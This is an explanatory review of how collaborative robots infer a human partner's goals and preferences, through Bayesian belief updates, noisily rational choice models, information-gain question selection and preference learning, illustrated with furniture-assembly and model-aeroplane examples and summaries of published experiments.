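# How robots learn a human partner's objectives by asking questions, and why people are hard to predict

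## The problem, and the mathematics of beliefs and questions

Human-robot collaboration is a branch of robotics in which a person and a robot work as a team on one task, usually physical and often at the same bench. *Human-robot collaboration and machine learning* (Semeraro, Griffiths and Cangelosi, 2021) reviewed 45 such experiments from 2015 to 2020, most of them with a robot arm that handed over, held or helped to assemble something. What the person wants from the task is their objective, and a robot rarely receives a full description of it. The robot can infer the objective by watching the person, ask about it, or act so that the person's next move reveals more about it. All of these depend on a partner model, the robot's representation of how this person chooses what to do.

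Suppose a robot is helping a person build a piece of furniture from parts that could make a chair, a stool or a table. The robot can fetch parts and hold them in place, but nobody has told it which of the three the person wants to build.

The robot may not know the person's goal, preference or next action. The goal is the end state the person is working towards, such as a finished chair, stool or table. The preference is how they like to reach it when there are several ways, such as attaching the legs or the back first. The next action is the part they will reach for in a moment. Knowing one of these doesn't necessarily reveal the others. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) describe a person who asks for oatmeal without specifying milk or water, the toppings, or the order of the steps. A robot can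 also predict the next action without knowing the goal. Chairs, stools and tables all need legs, so it can often guess that the person will need a leg next. In one experiment that Semeraro and colleagues reviewed, a robot predicted the next step of a chair assembly about as well as people could.

### Rewards and noisy choices

Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In an assembly task, a state records which parts are joined, an action is fetching or fitting a part, and the transition rule includes the chance that a screw doesn't hold. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state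 and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted reward expected afterwards.

The reward function scores states or actions by how much the person values them. A common form is a weighted sum of features:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

Each feature φ is something the robot can measure, and each weight w is how much the person cares about it. Suppose the furniture builder gives a weight of 2 to a half-built frame that stands up by itself and a weight of −1 to a long reach across the bench. Fitting the legs first takes one long reach and leaves a standing frame, so it scores 2 − 1 = 1. Fitting the back first involves neither, so it scores 0. The features can be any function of the state, however complicated, so *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*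 (2017) treats the weighted sum as no loss of expressiveness.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the reward function that best explains a person's observed behaviour. Many reward functions explain the same behaviour, including one that scores everything at zero, so a method needs further assumptions to choose among them.

One of those assumptions concerns how people choose. If the robot took the builder for a perfect optimiser, a single fumbled part would rule out the true objective. The usual alternative is noisily rational choice, which the literature often calls Boltzmann rationality:

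P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

Dividing each option's term by the sum over all the options gives the probability that the person chooses it. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best one. With the scores above, a builder starts with the legs 73% of the time at β = 1 and 90% of the time at β = 2.2.

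Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that this one rule applies to many kinds of human behavior. A demonstration is a choice among all the motions the person could have shown, and pressing the off switch is a choice between stopping the robot and letting it carry on. They also derived the rule from the fairly modest premise that a person's choices come, on average, within some distance of the best available reward. If we know only this, the distribution that adds no further assumptions is the exponential one, and a larger distance means a lower β.

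Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes two mathematical weaknesses of the rule. First, we can infer only the product of β and the scale of the rewards from a person's choices. If we double all the builder's weights and halve β, every prediction stays the same, so saying that somebody has a β of 2.2 is meaningless until the scale is fixed. Second, the rule counts near-duplicates as separate options. If four identical legs and one seat panel are on the bench, all of equal value, the rule gives an 80% chance that the person picks up a leg. For a person who sees the choice as "leg or seat", the chance might be 50%. Pitis points to an established remedy from economics, which groups similar options and applies the rule first between groups and then within them.

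### Beliefs, answers and bits

The robot's belief is its probability distribution over the person's possible objectives. For example, based on earlier jobs, it might start with probabilities of 0.5 for the chair, 0.3 for the stool and 0.2 for the table. When it observes something new, it updates these using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each objective's old probability by the probability of the observation if that objective were the true one, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

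Now the person picks up a leg. Suppose that stool and table builders always begin with a leg, while half of all chair builders begin with the back panel. Multiplying the prior beliefs by the probabilities of starting with a leg gives 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2. After rescaling, the belief is 0.33 chair, 0.40 stool and 0.27 table, so the stool is now more likely than the chair. The one-half figure for chair builders is an average over different ways of making a chair. Ghose and colleagues take the same approach with their robot, which holds several policies for each goal and averages over them with equal weight.

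What an action reveals about the goal also depends on what the robot already knows about the person's preference, which the average doesn't show. If the robot knew that this person always starts with the legs, choosing a leg first would be equally likely under all three goals, and the robot's belief about the goal would not change.

Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. With logarithms to base 2 it comes out in bits:

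H = −Σ p log₂ p

The robot's starting belief has an entropy of about 1.49 bits, on a scale where certainty is 0 and an even three-way split is 1.58. Information gain is the fall in entropy that the robot expects from an answer or an observation, averaged over the possible outcomes and weighted by their probability. A single outcome can still leave the robot less sure than before. When the person reached for the leg, the entropy rose from 1.49 to 1.57 bits. If the person had reached for the back panel, it would have dropped to zero. Averaged over both outcomes, the information gain from watching the first move was about 0.31 bits.

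Starting again from its initial belief, the robot can do better by asking the person, "Does it have a back?" If the person always answers correctly, "yes" means the goal is the chair, while "no" leaves the stool at 0.6 and the table at 0.4, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. Each answer has a probability of one half, so the expected remaining entropy is 0.49 bits and the question gains 1 bit. "Is it for sitting on?" gains only 0.72 bits, because the robot is already 80% sure the answer is yes. With three goals, the robot could simply ask which one it is and remove all 1.49 bits of uncertainty at once. With dozens of goals, or no list at all, it has to find a question that divides the possibilities. The same calculation applies when the robot asks the person to compare two ways of doing the job.

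People misspeak, mishear and change the subject, so suppose one answer in ten is wrong. After a "yes", the belief is now 0.90 chair, 0.06 stool and 0.04 table, with an entropy of 0.57 bits. After a "no", it is 0.10, 0.54 and 0.36, with an entropy of 1.34 bits. The average entropy is 0.95 bits, so the errors reduce the question's expected information gain by nearly half, from 1 bit to about 0.53.

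Under the noisily rational rule, this depends on β. The figures below assume that giving the correct answer is worth 1 more to the person than giving the wrong one.

| β | Share of answers that are right | Gain from "Does it have a back?" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 bits |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 4 | 98% | 0.87 bits |
| no limit | 100% | 1 bit |

The value of a question therefore depends on who answers it. Misjudging that person's reliability makes the robot learn less well, and overestimating it does more harm than underestimating it. If the robot assumes perfect answers, a single mistaken "yes" sets the probabilities of the stool and the table to exactly zero, and multiplying by later evidence can't raise them again. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports the same pattern in experiments with simulated humans, which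 are programs that stand in for people. Overestimating β led to poor reward inference when the simulated human was error-prone, while underestimating it did much less harm. A robot can also estimate β from behaviour instead of assuming it.

Shortcuts in the calculation can change which question the robot picks. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking robot called BALI that scores questions by their expected reduction in entropy but, for simplicity, treats every possible answer as equally likely. That is true for "Does it have a back?" but not for "Is it for sitting on?", which the shortcut would credit with 1.01 bits instead of 0.72, just enough to rank it above the better question. The size of the error depends on how lopsided the belief already is, and it is hard to guess how often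 this matters in a kitchen.

Several of the robots here use receding-horizon planning to turn a belief into an action. The robot looks a few steps ahead, alternating its own possible moves with the person's likely replies, and scores the outcome of each branch. It takes the first step of the best branch, watches what the person does, updates its belief and plans again. At the bench, fetching the back panel now helps only if the goal is the chair. Fetching the remaining legs helps with all three goals, and once the legs are in place, the person has to reach for a part that distinguishes the goals. A planner that looks only one step ahead would not predict that the person's next reach will be informative.

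### Five things called unpredictable

Lee (2017), in *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, grouped most of the field's problems, very roughly, as uncertainty minimisation, since most of them stem from unpredictable behaviour. That is reasonable, but "unpredictability" covers at least five different things, and collecting more data does not solve them all. Data reduce the robot's uncertainty about a quantity that stays fixed and is among the robot's hypotheses. If the quantity changes or is not among those hypotheses, more data may do nothing or may do harm.

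Random slips are the mildest case, as when the builder grabs the wrong screw or says "yes" while thinking of something else. If the errors are independent, the robot can correct for them by repeating the question. With answers that are 90% reliable, one "yes" puts the probability that the goal is the chair at 0.90, a second puts it at 0.988, and a third at 0.999. The robot can become nearly certain of the goal this way, but the next action stays uncertain because a person who slips one time in ten will keep doing so. Repetition doesn't help when the errors share a cause. Someone who takes "back" to mean the underside of the seat will give the same wrong answer every time. Reliability can also differ between questions, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a study of feedback to language models, lets β vary with how trustworthy each answer is likely to be.

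A robot that explains deviations from the best course only through β treats personal habits as random errors. For example, a builder may always start with the back, even though starting with the legs scores higher. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) replaces noise in each individual choice with a distribution over whole policies. This allows a person to deviate in a consistent way, and the robot can learn the pattern within a short episode. In the paper's experiments, this method predicted human behaviour better than the noisily rational rule did. More data help most with habits, because both the goal and the next action become easier to predict, provided that the robot can represent the habit.

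When a person changes goals, the evidence the robot has already gathered misleads it. Suppose each part a builder picks up favours the builder's current goal over the alternative by nine to one. Three chair parts multiply the odds of chair over stool by 729. If the builder then decides to make a stool instead, it takes three stool parts just to return the odds to where they started, and after ten chair parts it would take ten. The more evidence the robot has for the old goal, the longer it takes to recognise the new one, unless its model allows for a switch, and many models do not. Ghose and colleagues (2026) assume that people keep one goal for the whole interaction, and leave changing goals to future work. The evaluation of BALI made the same assumption.

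A person's behaviour may also fall outside the robot's hypotheses, which the field calls misspecification. Suppose the person is building a bench, which is not on the robot's list of possible goals. They truthfully answer that it has no back, which leaves the stool at 0.6 and the table at 0.4. They then pick up a long top, which fits a table nine times better than a stool, and the probability of a table rises to 86%. A second such part raises it to 98%. Bayes' rule only divides probability among the listed goals, so the belief concentrates on whichever is least wrong, and entropy falls even though none of them is correct.

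The missing hypothesis can also be about how the person chooses. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared two ways of inferring a simulated human's reward. One used the correct model of the human's irrationality, and the other always assumed noisily rational choice. Using the wrong model harmed the inference far more than the irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted walker in a grid world heads for a small reward nearby because the large one lies beyond the few steps they look ahead. A robot that assumes the walker considered both rewards concludes that the small one must be nearly as good as the large one, and more walks like this would strengthen that conclusion.

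Last, a partner may adapt to the robot. Once the robot starts handing over legs, the builder stops fetching them, and a partner model that learned "this person fetches legs" is out of date. The data describe the pair, so they become outdated whenever either partner changes. In a more hopeful version of the problem, the change dies down over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person who is still finding out what they want and makes noisily rational choices based on their current estimate. The model assumes that the estimate's total error grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average error per step goes to zero. However, this person is learning about their own rewards, not reacting to a robot, and two partners who keep adjusting to each other may never settle down.

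### Measuring whether the robot helps

Experiments on these robots report different measures. Prediction accuracy is the share of moments at which the robot correctly predicts the person's goal or next action. Idle time is how long one partner waits for the other, and completion time runs from the first step to the finished piece. Extra steps are actions the task did not need, such as fetching a back panel for a stool. Ratings come from a questionnaire people fill in afterwards.

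These measures sometimes improve together, but not always. A question can raise accuracy while adding idle time, because the builder stops to answer it. A robot that keeps handing over parts can cut the builder's idle time but lengthen the job if half of the parts have to come off again. Accuracy also counts every step equally. A robot that predicts nineteen steps out of twenty correctly is 95% accurate, even if the step it misses is the one where the glue is setting and the mistake ruins the chair. Arora and Doshi warn that two policies may differ in just one state and still lead to very different results, if the correct action in that state is crucial to the task. They recommend comparing how much reward the learned and the true policies earn.

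In BALI's simulated trials, two methods named the right goal about equally often but differed widely in how many extra steps their sessions contained. Ghose and colleagues compared BALI with GOOD, an earlier method that infers open-ended goals from dialogue alone, over 967 simulated cooking sessions. With its questions switched off, BALI named the right goal 57.50% of the time and GOOD 56.69%, yet sessions with BALI contained 4.90 extra steps on average and those with GOOD 13.44. The difference may be partly because the right goal was among BALI's top three guesses more often, 98.09% of the time against 89.75%. GOOD also acts on its single best guess, whereas BALI plans ahead and favours actions that suit several plausible goals, so it can fetch something useful even when it is wrong about the dish.

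People's ratings of a robot can change even when its work does not. Lee describes an experiment by Takayama and colleagues in which 273 people watched animated robots but did not work with them. The participants found a robot more appealing, and its behaviour easier to read, when it showed some forethought before acting.

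## Comparison questions asked before the work begins

A robot can learn some of what a person wants before they start working together. In active preference-based reward learning, the robot shows the person two trajectories, each a complete motion from start to finish, and the person picks the one they prefer. The robot updates its belief about the person's reward weights, chooses a new pair based on that belief, and asks again. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) developed a version of this method that later work built on. They used comparisons because people find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or a motion of a many-jointed robot arm, and just as hard to rate a motion numerically.

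The robot needs to know how likely each answer is under any given set of weights. The usual assumption is noisily rational choice, applied to whole trajectories:

P(picks A | w) = exp(w · Φ(A)) / [exp(w · Φ(A)) + exp(w · Φ(B))]

Here w is the list of weights, Φ(A) is the list of features added up along trajectory A, and w · Φ(A) is A's total reward. Bayes' rule then gives the update:

new belief in w ∝ P(answer | w) × old belief in w

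The formula has no separate β because the overall size of w has the same effect. So the robot learns how reliably the person answers as well as what they prefer.

### Volume removal and information gain

Sadigh and colleagues chose each question by volume removal. Picture the belief as a volume of 1 spread over all the possible weights. When answer q arrives, the robot multiplies the belief in each w by P(q | w), and before it rescales, some of the volume has gone. Write P̄(q) for the average of P(q | w) over the belief, which is the robot's own forecast of that answer. The volume left is P̄(q), so the loss is 1 − P̄(q). Answer q comes up with probability P̄(q), which makes the expected loss

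Σ P̄(q) × (1 − P̄(q)) = 1 − Σ P̄(q)²

With two options, the formula reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the forecast is fifty-fifty. Because it depends only on the forecast, it gives this same value whether half of the plausible weights strongly favour A and the other half B, or nobody can tell A from B.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, imagine a household robot that considers every arm speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be right. Using volume removal, the robot splits the range in half by asking whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1. Suppose the person loses one unit of reward for every metre per second the arm is above or below their ideal speed.

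| Speeds offered (m/s) | Robot's forecast | Expected volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 5 | 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 4.9 or 5.1 | 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 0.007 bits |
| 1 or 3 | 27% / 73% | 0.40 | 0.26 bits |
| 2 or 8 | 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 0.76 bits |

Someone who wants 8 m/s will choose 5.1 over 4.9 only 55% of the time, so the answer is nearly random and barely changes the robot's belief. Volume removal nevertheless ranks that question above "1 or 3", which yields more than thirty times as much information. It also gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical motions. Bıyık and colleagues proved that identical options get this score however many the question offers. They think the rule works in practice only because the search for the best question tends to get stuck on a decent one before it reaches the useless maximum. APReL, a modular software library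 for this kind of learning, includes volume removal among its techniques.

Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing the question with the largest information gain instead, which can also be written from the side of the answer:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty when answering, averaged over the weights the robot thinks possible. For "4.9 or 5.1" the difference is 1 − 0.993, and for "2 or 8" it is 1 − 0.24. The rule therefore favours easy questions without a separate term for ease, and it takes about as much computation as volume removal. But it can't make a question easy for everybody. A person who wants exactly 5 m/s will find 2 and 8 equally bad.

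Both rules pick one question at a time without planning the whole sequence. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues claimed that this shortcut is guaranteed to lose little under information gain. In 2020, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues wrote in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that no such guarantee holds. The guarantee would require questions to lose value as answers accumulate, which can fail to happen when the robot picks each question in response to earlier answers. Their stopping rule gives each question a penalty in bits, and the robot stops when no question would gain more than its penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 bits, the robot would ask about 2 or 8 but not about 4.9 or 5.1. The proof that this is the best time to stop also assumes that questions lose value, so a robot may stop too early if one answer would have made a later question worth asking.

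### Testing the two rules

Bıyık and colleagues compared the rules on three robot tasks and one abstract system. Driver is a simulated car on a highway, with features such as speed and distance to other vehicles. Tosser is a simulated robot that throws an object towards baskets. Fetch is a robot arm that reaches for a target near an obstacle. They used Fetch both in simulation and as a physical robot.

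In the simulations, the robot chose from 500,000 ready-made questions, and the team repeated each experiment 100 times with random true weights. They measured alignment, which is 1 when the learned weights point in the same direction as the true ones and 0 when the two are unrelated. The robot learned faster on every task when it chose questions by information gain. The simulated humans also gave fewer wrong answers to these questions, especially early on, when a wrong answer can send later questions in the wrong direction. This was a favourable test, since the simulated humans made mistakes in exactly the way the robot assumed.

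Fifteen people then took part in the Driver and Tosser experiments, and twelve in the one with the physical Fetch robot. Each answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced which. On all three tasks, they rated the information-gain questions as easier and were less often unable to tell the two options apart, although the second difference was statistically significant only on Driver and Tosser. At the end of those two tasks, they watched one trajectory built from each learned reward and on average preferred the one from information gain. Real people's true weights are unknown, so their wrong answers can't be counted, and the evidence about wrong answers comes only from the simulations. The team had asked participants to rank the features in plain words beforehand, to encourage consistency, which may have made their preferences clearer than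 most people's would be.

The researchers tried adding a third answer, "about equal", in the simulations only. The model has a parameter δ for the smallest difference that a person notices:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

With δ = 1, as in the experiments, a person who sees two identical motions says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each motion 27% of the time. The answers are no longer equally likely, so identical options lose their perfect score under volume removal. If A is better by 2.2 units of reward, adding the third answer lowers the chance of a wrong choice from 10% to 4%, and the person says "about equal" 19% of the time. The simulated humans made fewer mistakes when they could say "about equal", partly because that answer never counted as a mistake. The third answer helped volume removal a great deal, but learning was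 still faster with information gain.

### A demonstration first

An answer to a two-option question carries at most 1 bit. Finding a single speed between 0 and 10 to the nearest 0.1 would take at least seven answers, even if every answer were correct, and most rewards have several weights to learn. Bıyık (2022) explains in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that a comparison tells the robot only which whole trajectory the person prefers, whereas a demonstration shows what the person does at every step. But demonstrations are often poor, because few people can steer a robot arm well. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) therefore combined demonstrations with comparisons in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, and Bıyık and colleagues extended the work in 2020 under the name DemPref.

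DemPref uses the demonstrations to set the starting belief:

b₀(w) ∝ exp(β_D × w · Φ(demonstrations)) × prior(w)

The parameter β_D sets how much the robot trusts the person's steering. The robot asks comparison questions after the demonstration. A demonstration contains the same information whenever it arrives, but questions chosen afterwards can target whatever it left unclear. If the person steered the arm slowly and kept it low, the robot doesn't know which of the two mattered more, so it can ask the person to choose between a slow, high motion and a fast, low one.

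In simulation, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons achieved the same alignment as 30 comparisons alone on Driver, 20 on Fetch and 35 on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing task. More demonstrations did not always help. On Fetch, where good demonstrations are harder to produce, starting with three worked less well than starting with one, because poor demonstrations concentrate the robot's belief on the wrong objectives. In a separate experiment, giving the same demonstration before the comparisons was consistently but only slightly better than giving it afterward, so most of the benefit came from having a demonstration at all.

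The team also ran a study in which 15 people trained the physical Fetch robot in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They preferred the mixed method and thought its robot did the task better. Some of the robots trained only on demonstrations had learned to avoid the obstacle so strongly that, in a new layout, they never reached for the target. However, participants did not find the mixed method easier to use. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question. It chose questions by volume removal, which seems to be why one participant complained about confusing pairs.

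### Asking which feature decided it

A comparison doesn't reveal why the person chose as they did. Someone who prefers the slower of two cars may dislike speed, or the faster car may have come too close to another vehicle. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) adds a second question after each comparison, asking which feature was most responsible for the choice. The paper models the probability that the person names a feature as rising exponentially with the feature's weight multiplied by how much the two trajectories differ on it. The robot multiplies this probability by the probability of the comparison answer and updates its belief using both answers at once.

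They tested this on driving, with seven features and simulated humans who answered up to 40 questions. The extra question made learning faster, whether the simulated humans answered perfectly or made mistakes. In the user study, ten students answered 20 questions of each type and then judged cars driven according to the two learned rewards in ten new situations. The students chose the car trained with feature questions 74% of the time.

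Part of the benefit may come from better comparisons. In a pilot with a few people, Basu and colleagues estimated a β of 1.6 for ordinary comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with a feature question attached. They suggest the robot chose pairs that differed in only a few respects, which made them easier to judge. Participants also said thinking about features helped them compare.

A more detailed model of the person can make the robot's learning worse. Letting simulated humans skip the feature question when unsure improved learning. In one example, the share of the belief close to the true weights rose from 0.6 to 0.8. But when the robot's model also predicted when people would skip, that share fell to 0.23. Basu and colleagues suspected that volume removal, the method they used to choose questions, was working badly with the more detailed model.

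Feature questions also work only if people understand the features, and the person can only name a feature that the robot already has. If a neural network learned the robot's features, the robot may have no meaningful answer choices to offer.

### Letting people see the robot improve

When a robot chooses questions by information gain, it keeps showing the person mediocre motions even as it learns what they want. Information gain favors options that the robot's current estimate scores equally but that differ from each other as much as possible. As the estimate approaches the truth, the person's true reward for those options gets close to zero.

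Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* with an algorithm called CMA-ES-IG. It builds on CMA-ES, an established search method that draws candidate motions from a probability distribution, has the person rank a few, and shifts the distribution towards the favourites. The motions get better from round to round, but they tend to look alike, which makes them hard to rank. CMA-ES-IG draws many candidates and shows only a few that differ clearly from one another. In the later journal version, *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm sorts the candidates into clusters and shows the centre of each, without calculating information gain directly.

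In the simulations, 100 simulated humans ranked four trajectories at a time for 30 rounds. With 8, 16 and 32 features, the average reward of the trajectories they were shown stayed within 0.003 of zero under information gain and was between 0.53 and 0.75 under CMA-ES-IG. Fourteen people then taught two physical robots, an arm that handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small tabletop robot called Blossom that gestured to express happiness, sadness or anger. After about five minutes with each method, they rated statements such as "The robot has become more competent over time because of my interaction with it."

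| Measure | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with 4 features, simulated | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Alignment with 32 features, simulated | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Robot seemed to adapt, 14 people (0 to 8) | 4.48 | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| Ease of use, 14 people (0 to 8) | 5.13 | 4.87 | 5.50 |
| Average rank, 14 people (2 is best) | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.48 |

Participants saw significantly more adaptation with CMA-ES-IG than with CMA-ES or information gain, and ranked it highest overall. It was significantly easier to use than CMA-ES, but not significantly easier than information gain. The two robots in the study had four and six learned features. In the abstract simulations, information gain was the more accurate method at four and eight features, so participants may well have preferred a method that learned their weights slightly less accurately. The accuracy gap was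 smaller on four simulated robot tasks. Participants could press a button at any time to see the robot's best guess so far, but they still thought the information-gain robot had adapted least.

The 2025 paper adds simulations but reports the same 14 participants as the 2024 paper. They were a convenience sample of university students aged 19 to 32, whereas the method is meant for assistive robots. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG produced a question in about 5 milliseconds and information gain took more than 6 seconds, a difference that might matter as much as the ratings.

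### Predicting the person's own actions

In all these answers, people say how the robot should behave. A partner model has to predict how the person will behave, and the same weights may not work for both. Basu and colleagues found in an earlier study that people thought they wanted an autonomous car to drive as they did, but actually wanted a more defensive one. A robot that learned its weights from these people's answers to comparison questions would drive the way they like. If it used the same weights to predict their driving, it would expect them to leave longer gaps and merge more gently than they really do.

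This also complicates the case for combining demonstrations with comparisons, because DemPref assumes that both come from the same weights. For the people in the driving study, a demonstration would show how they drive, while a comparison would show how they want to be driven. The demonstration would therefore be a poor starting point for the robot's own behaviour, though it would probably predict what the person will do next better than a comparison would.

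The questions leave out the interaction. In the driving questions, the other car follows the same fixed path in both options, and the person judges as an observer. The handover study comes closest to shared work, but even there the person ranks the arm's motions, and the robot doesn't learn when or how the person will reach for the cup.

How much the answers help a robot predict a person's actions during the work depends on what the compared features describe. If a furniture builder prefers to receive parts slowly and from the left, the robot can't tell from that whether they are building a chair or a stool. If the features describe the finished piece, the robot can infer the goal from the builder's answers and use it to help predict their next move. It would still miss a habit such as always starting with the back.

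The robot would also need a new estimate of the person's reliability, β. In the pilot by Basu and colleagues, β differed more than threefold between two ways of asking about the same kind of driving. The robot could not use either value to predict how reliably the same person will pick up the right part at a workbench.

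## Model aeroplane assembly: predicting each worker's next step

A robot can try to predict a person's steps at a workbench by first watching them do a shorter job. Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks*. Each participant put together a small practice assembly, and the robot learned from the order of their steps. It then tried to fetch the right parts early while the participant built a model aeroplane.

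Everybody builds the same aeroplane, so the goal is fixed and the robot has to learn each person's preference, which here means the order in which they like to do the steps. Learning it from a full demonstration beforehand is tedious for the person if the job is long, and pointless if the job happens only once, such as building a satellite.

### What a practice task can teach

The practice task comes from an earlier study without a robot, Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*. Weights on wings or propellers would be no use, because the practice task has neither. The team therefore described each step by six features that apply to any assembly. One is 1 when a step uses the same part as the step before and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for tools. The other four record whether the person does hard steps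 early or late, with separate versions for physical and mental effort:

early effort = (1 − ψ) × effort

late effort = ψ × effort

ψ (psi) is the share of the job already done. Take a job with one hard step (effort 6) and one easy step (effort 2), where ψ is 0 for the first step and 1 for the last. Leaving the hard step until last gives a late-effort total of 6, and starting with it gives 2, so a person with a large weight on late effort will save the hard step. The early and late totals always add up to 8 because the person has to do both steps, so only the difference between the two weights affects the order.

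The effort values are participants' own ratings, given after they tried each step. To separate the features, the team designed a practice step for each combination of low and high physical and mental effort. Screwing in a short bolt takes little of either, while a long bolt takes more physical effort. Threading a wire through three small spacers takes concentration, and threading a long wire through six takes both concentration and physical effort. The practice task had 6 steps and took people 3.8 minutes on average, compared with 17 steps and 8.8 minutes for the aeroplane.

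Nineteen graduate students completed a practice task and built the model aeroplane. Using weights learned from each student's practice task, the model predicted 87% of their aeroplane steps. Picking at random from the possible steps got 54% right. The same model with random weights got 83%, so the personal weights added only about four percentage points. Random weights probably do well because many people do similar steps in a row, which any positive weight on keeping the same part or tool predicts. The personal weights helped most at the first step, where the model picked correctly from three options for 11 of the 19 students.

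With only six practice steps, a coincidence can also look like a preference. One participant's last three practice steps happened to need more mental effort than the first three, so the model learned that this person saves mental effort for the end. The participant actually cared only about physical effort, and the model predicted their first aeroplane step incorrectly. Another participant left the propeller hub until last, apparently because they feared that the propellers would break during the other steps, a concern that none of the model's features covered.

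### Correcting the weights and asking about a missing feature

The 2023 robot can correct both kinds of error while the person works. It starts by learning the practice weights with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The method looks for weights whose predicted feature totals match the person's, and otherwise keeps the probabilities of the different orders as even as possible. The result is the noisily rational rule applied to whole orders of work. The robot reaches the weights by repeating one small correction:

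new weight = old weight + learning rate × (person's feature total − total the model expects)

Suppose the practice job has two possible orders, and the late-effort total is 1 if the hard step comes last and 0 if it comes first. With a weight of 0, the model gives each order a 50% chance, so the expected total is 0.5. The person leaves the hard step until last, so the actual total is 1 and the gap is 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, the weight rises to 0.5. The model now gives that order a 62% chance, so the next correction is smaller, at 0.38.

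The robot carries the weights over to the aeroplane unchanged. At each step, it works out which order of the remaining steps would earn the most reward and predicts that the person will take the first step in that order. It keeps one set of weights at a time, rather than a probability distribution over many, so that it can adapt while the person is working. As a result, it has no measure of its own uncertainty and can't calculate the information gain of a question.

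After a wrong prediction, the robot runs the learning procedure again on the aeroplane sequence. It has seen only part of that sequence, so it fills in the rest with samples from its current forecast. After two steps, 15 of the 17 steps are still samples, which should keep the early corrections small. Near the end, almost all the steps are ones the person has taken.

Changing the weights can't fix a prediction that went wrong because a feature was missing. Nemlekar and colleagues' robot therefore asks about missing features when the gap between an action's predicted and actual timing is more than three steps. It shows the person a list of candidate features and asks which of them matters, if any.

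Suppose the person attaches one propeller at step 1 and another at step 2, while the robot expected the main wing next and the second propeller at step 5. The gap is 5 − 2 = 3, so the robot adjusts its weights without asking a question. If it had expected the second propeller at step 6, the gap would be 4 and the robot would ask. If the person then chooses "keeping the same part", the robot adds that feature with a random starting weight and relearns the weights. One participant's session went much like this, and after the answer the robot correctly predicted that they would continue with the main wing once they had started on it.

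The rule takes little computation, but a gap in steps is only a rough sign of a missing feature. The robot may score two orders almost equally even though they put the propellers at opposite ends of the job, in which case an ordinary choice triggers the question. A missing feature that only swaps neighbouring steps never triggers it. If the forecast covers only the remaining steps, a gap of four is impossible once the person reaches step 14.

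### How much each component added

The table gives the share of steps that the robot predicted correctly with and without each component. All six differences are statistically significant.

| Component | Tested on | With | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice weights instead of random ones, preferences unchanged | 20 simulated humans | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Updating after wrong predictions, preferences reversed | 20 simulated humans | 0.69 | 0.62 |
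| Adding a missing feature | 20 simulated humans | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Practice weights instead of random ones | 18 people | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Updating after wrong predictions | 18 people | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Asking about a missing feature | 10 people | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The simulated humans did a practice job with 6 actions and a longer one with 10. The researchers chose the weights on the three reward features by hand, because random weights produced only a few distinct preferences. To make the practice misleading, they reversed preferences by replacing each weight w with 1 − w, so 0.9 became 0.1. Practice weights were then no better than random ones as a starting point, but after updating they were not significantly worse.

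In the simulations, the robot automatically received the missing feature whenever the gap exceeded three steps, so the results show how much a correct answer helps the robot but not whether people can give one. A version of the robot that added a feature after every wrong prediction did worse because it added features unrelated to the person's preference.

The researchers replayed the 18 people's recorded aeroplane sequences through different versions of the algorithm. Over 17 steps, the practice weights added about 0.4 correct predictions per aeroplane, and updating added about 0.8. Four minutes of practice is a long time for such a small gain. The practice would be more worthwhile if the same weights worked for many products, but the team tested only one.

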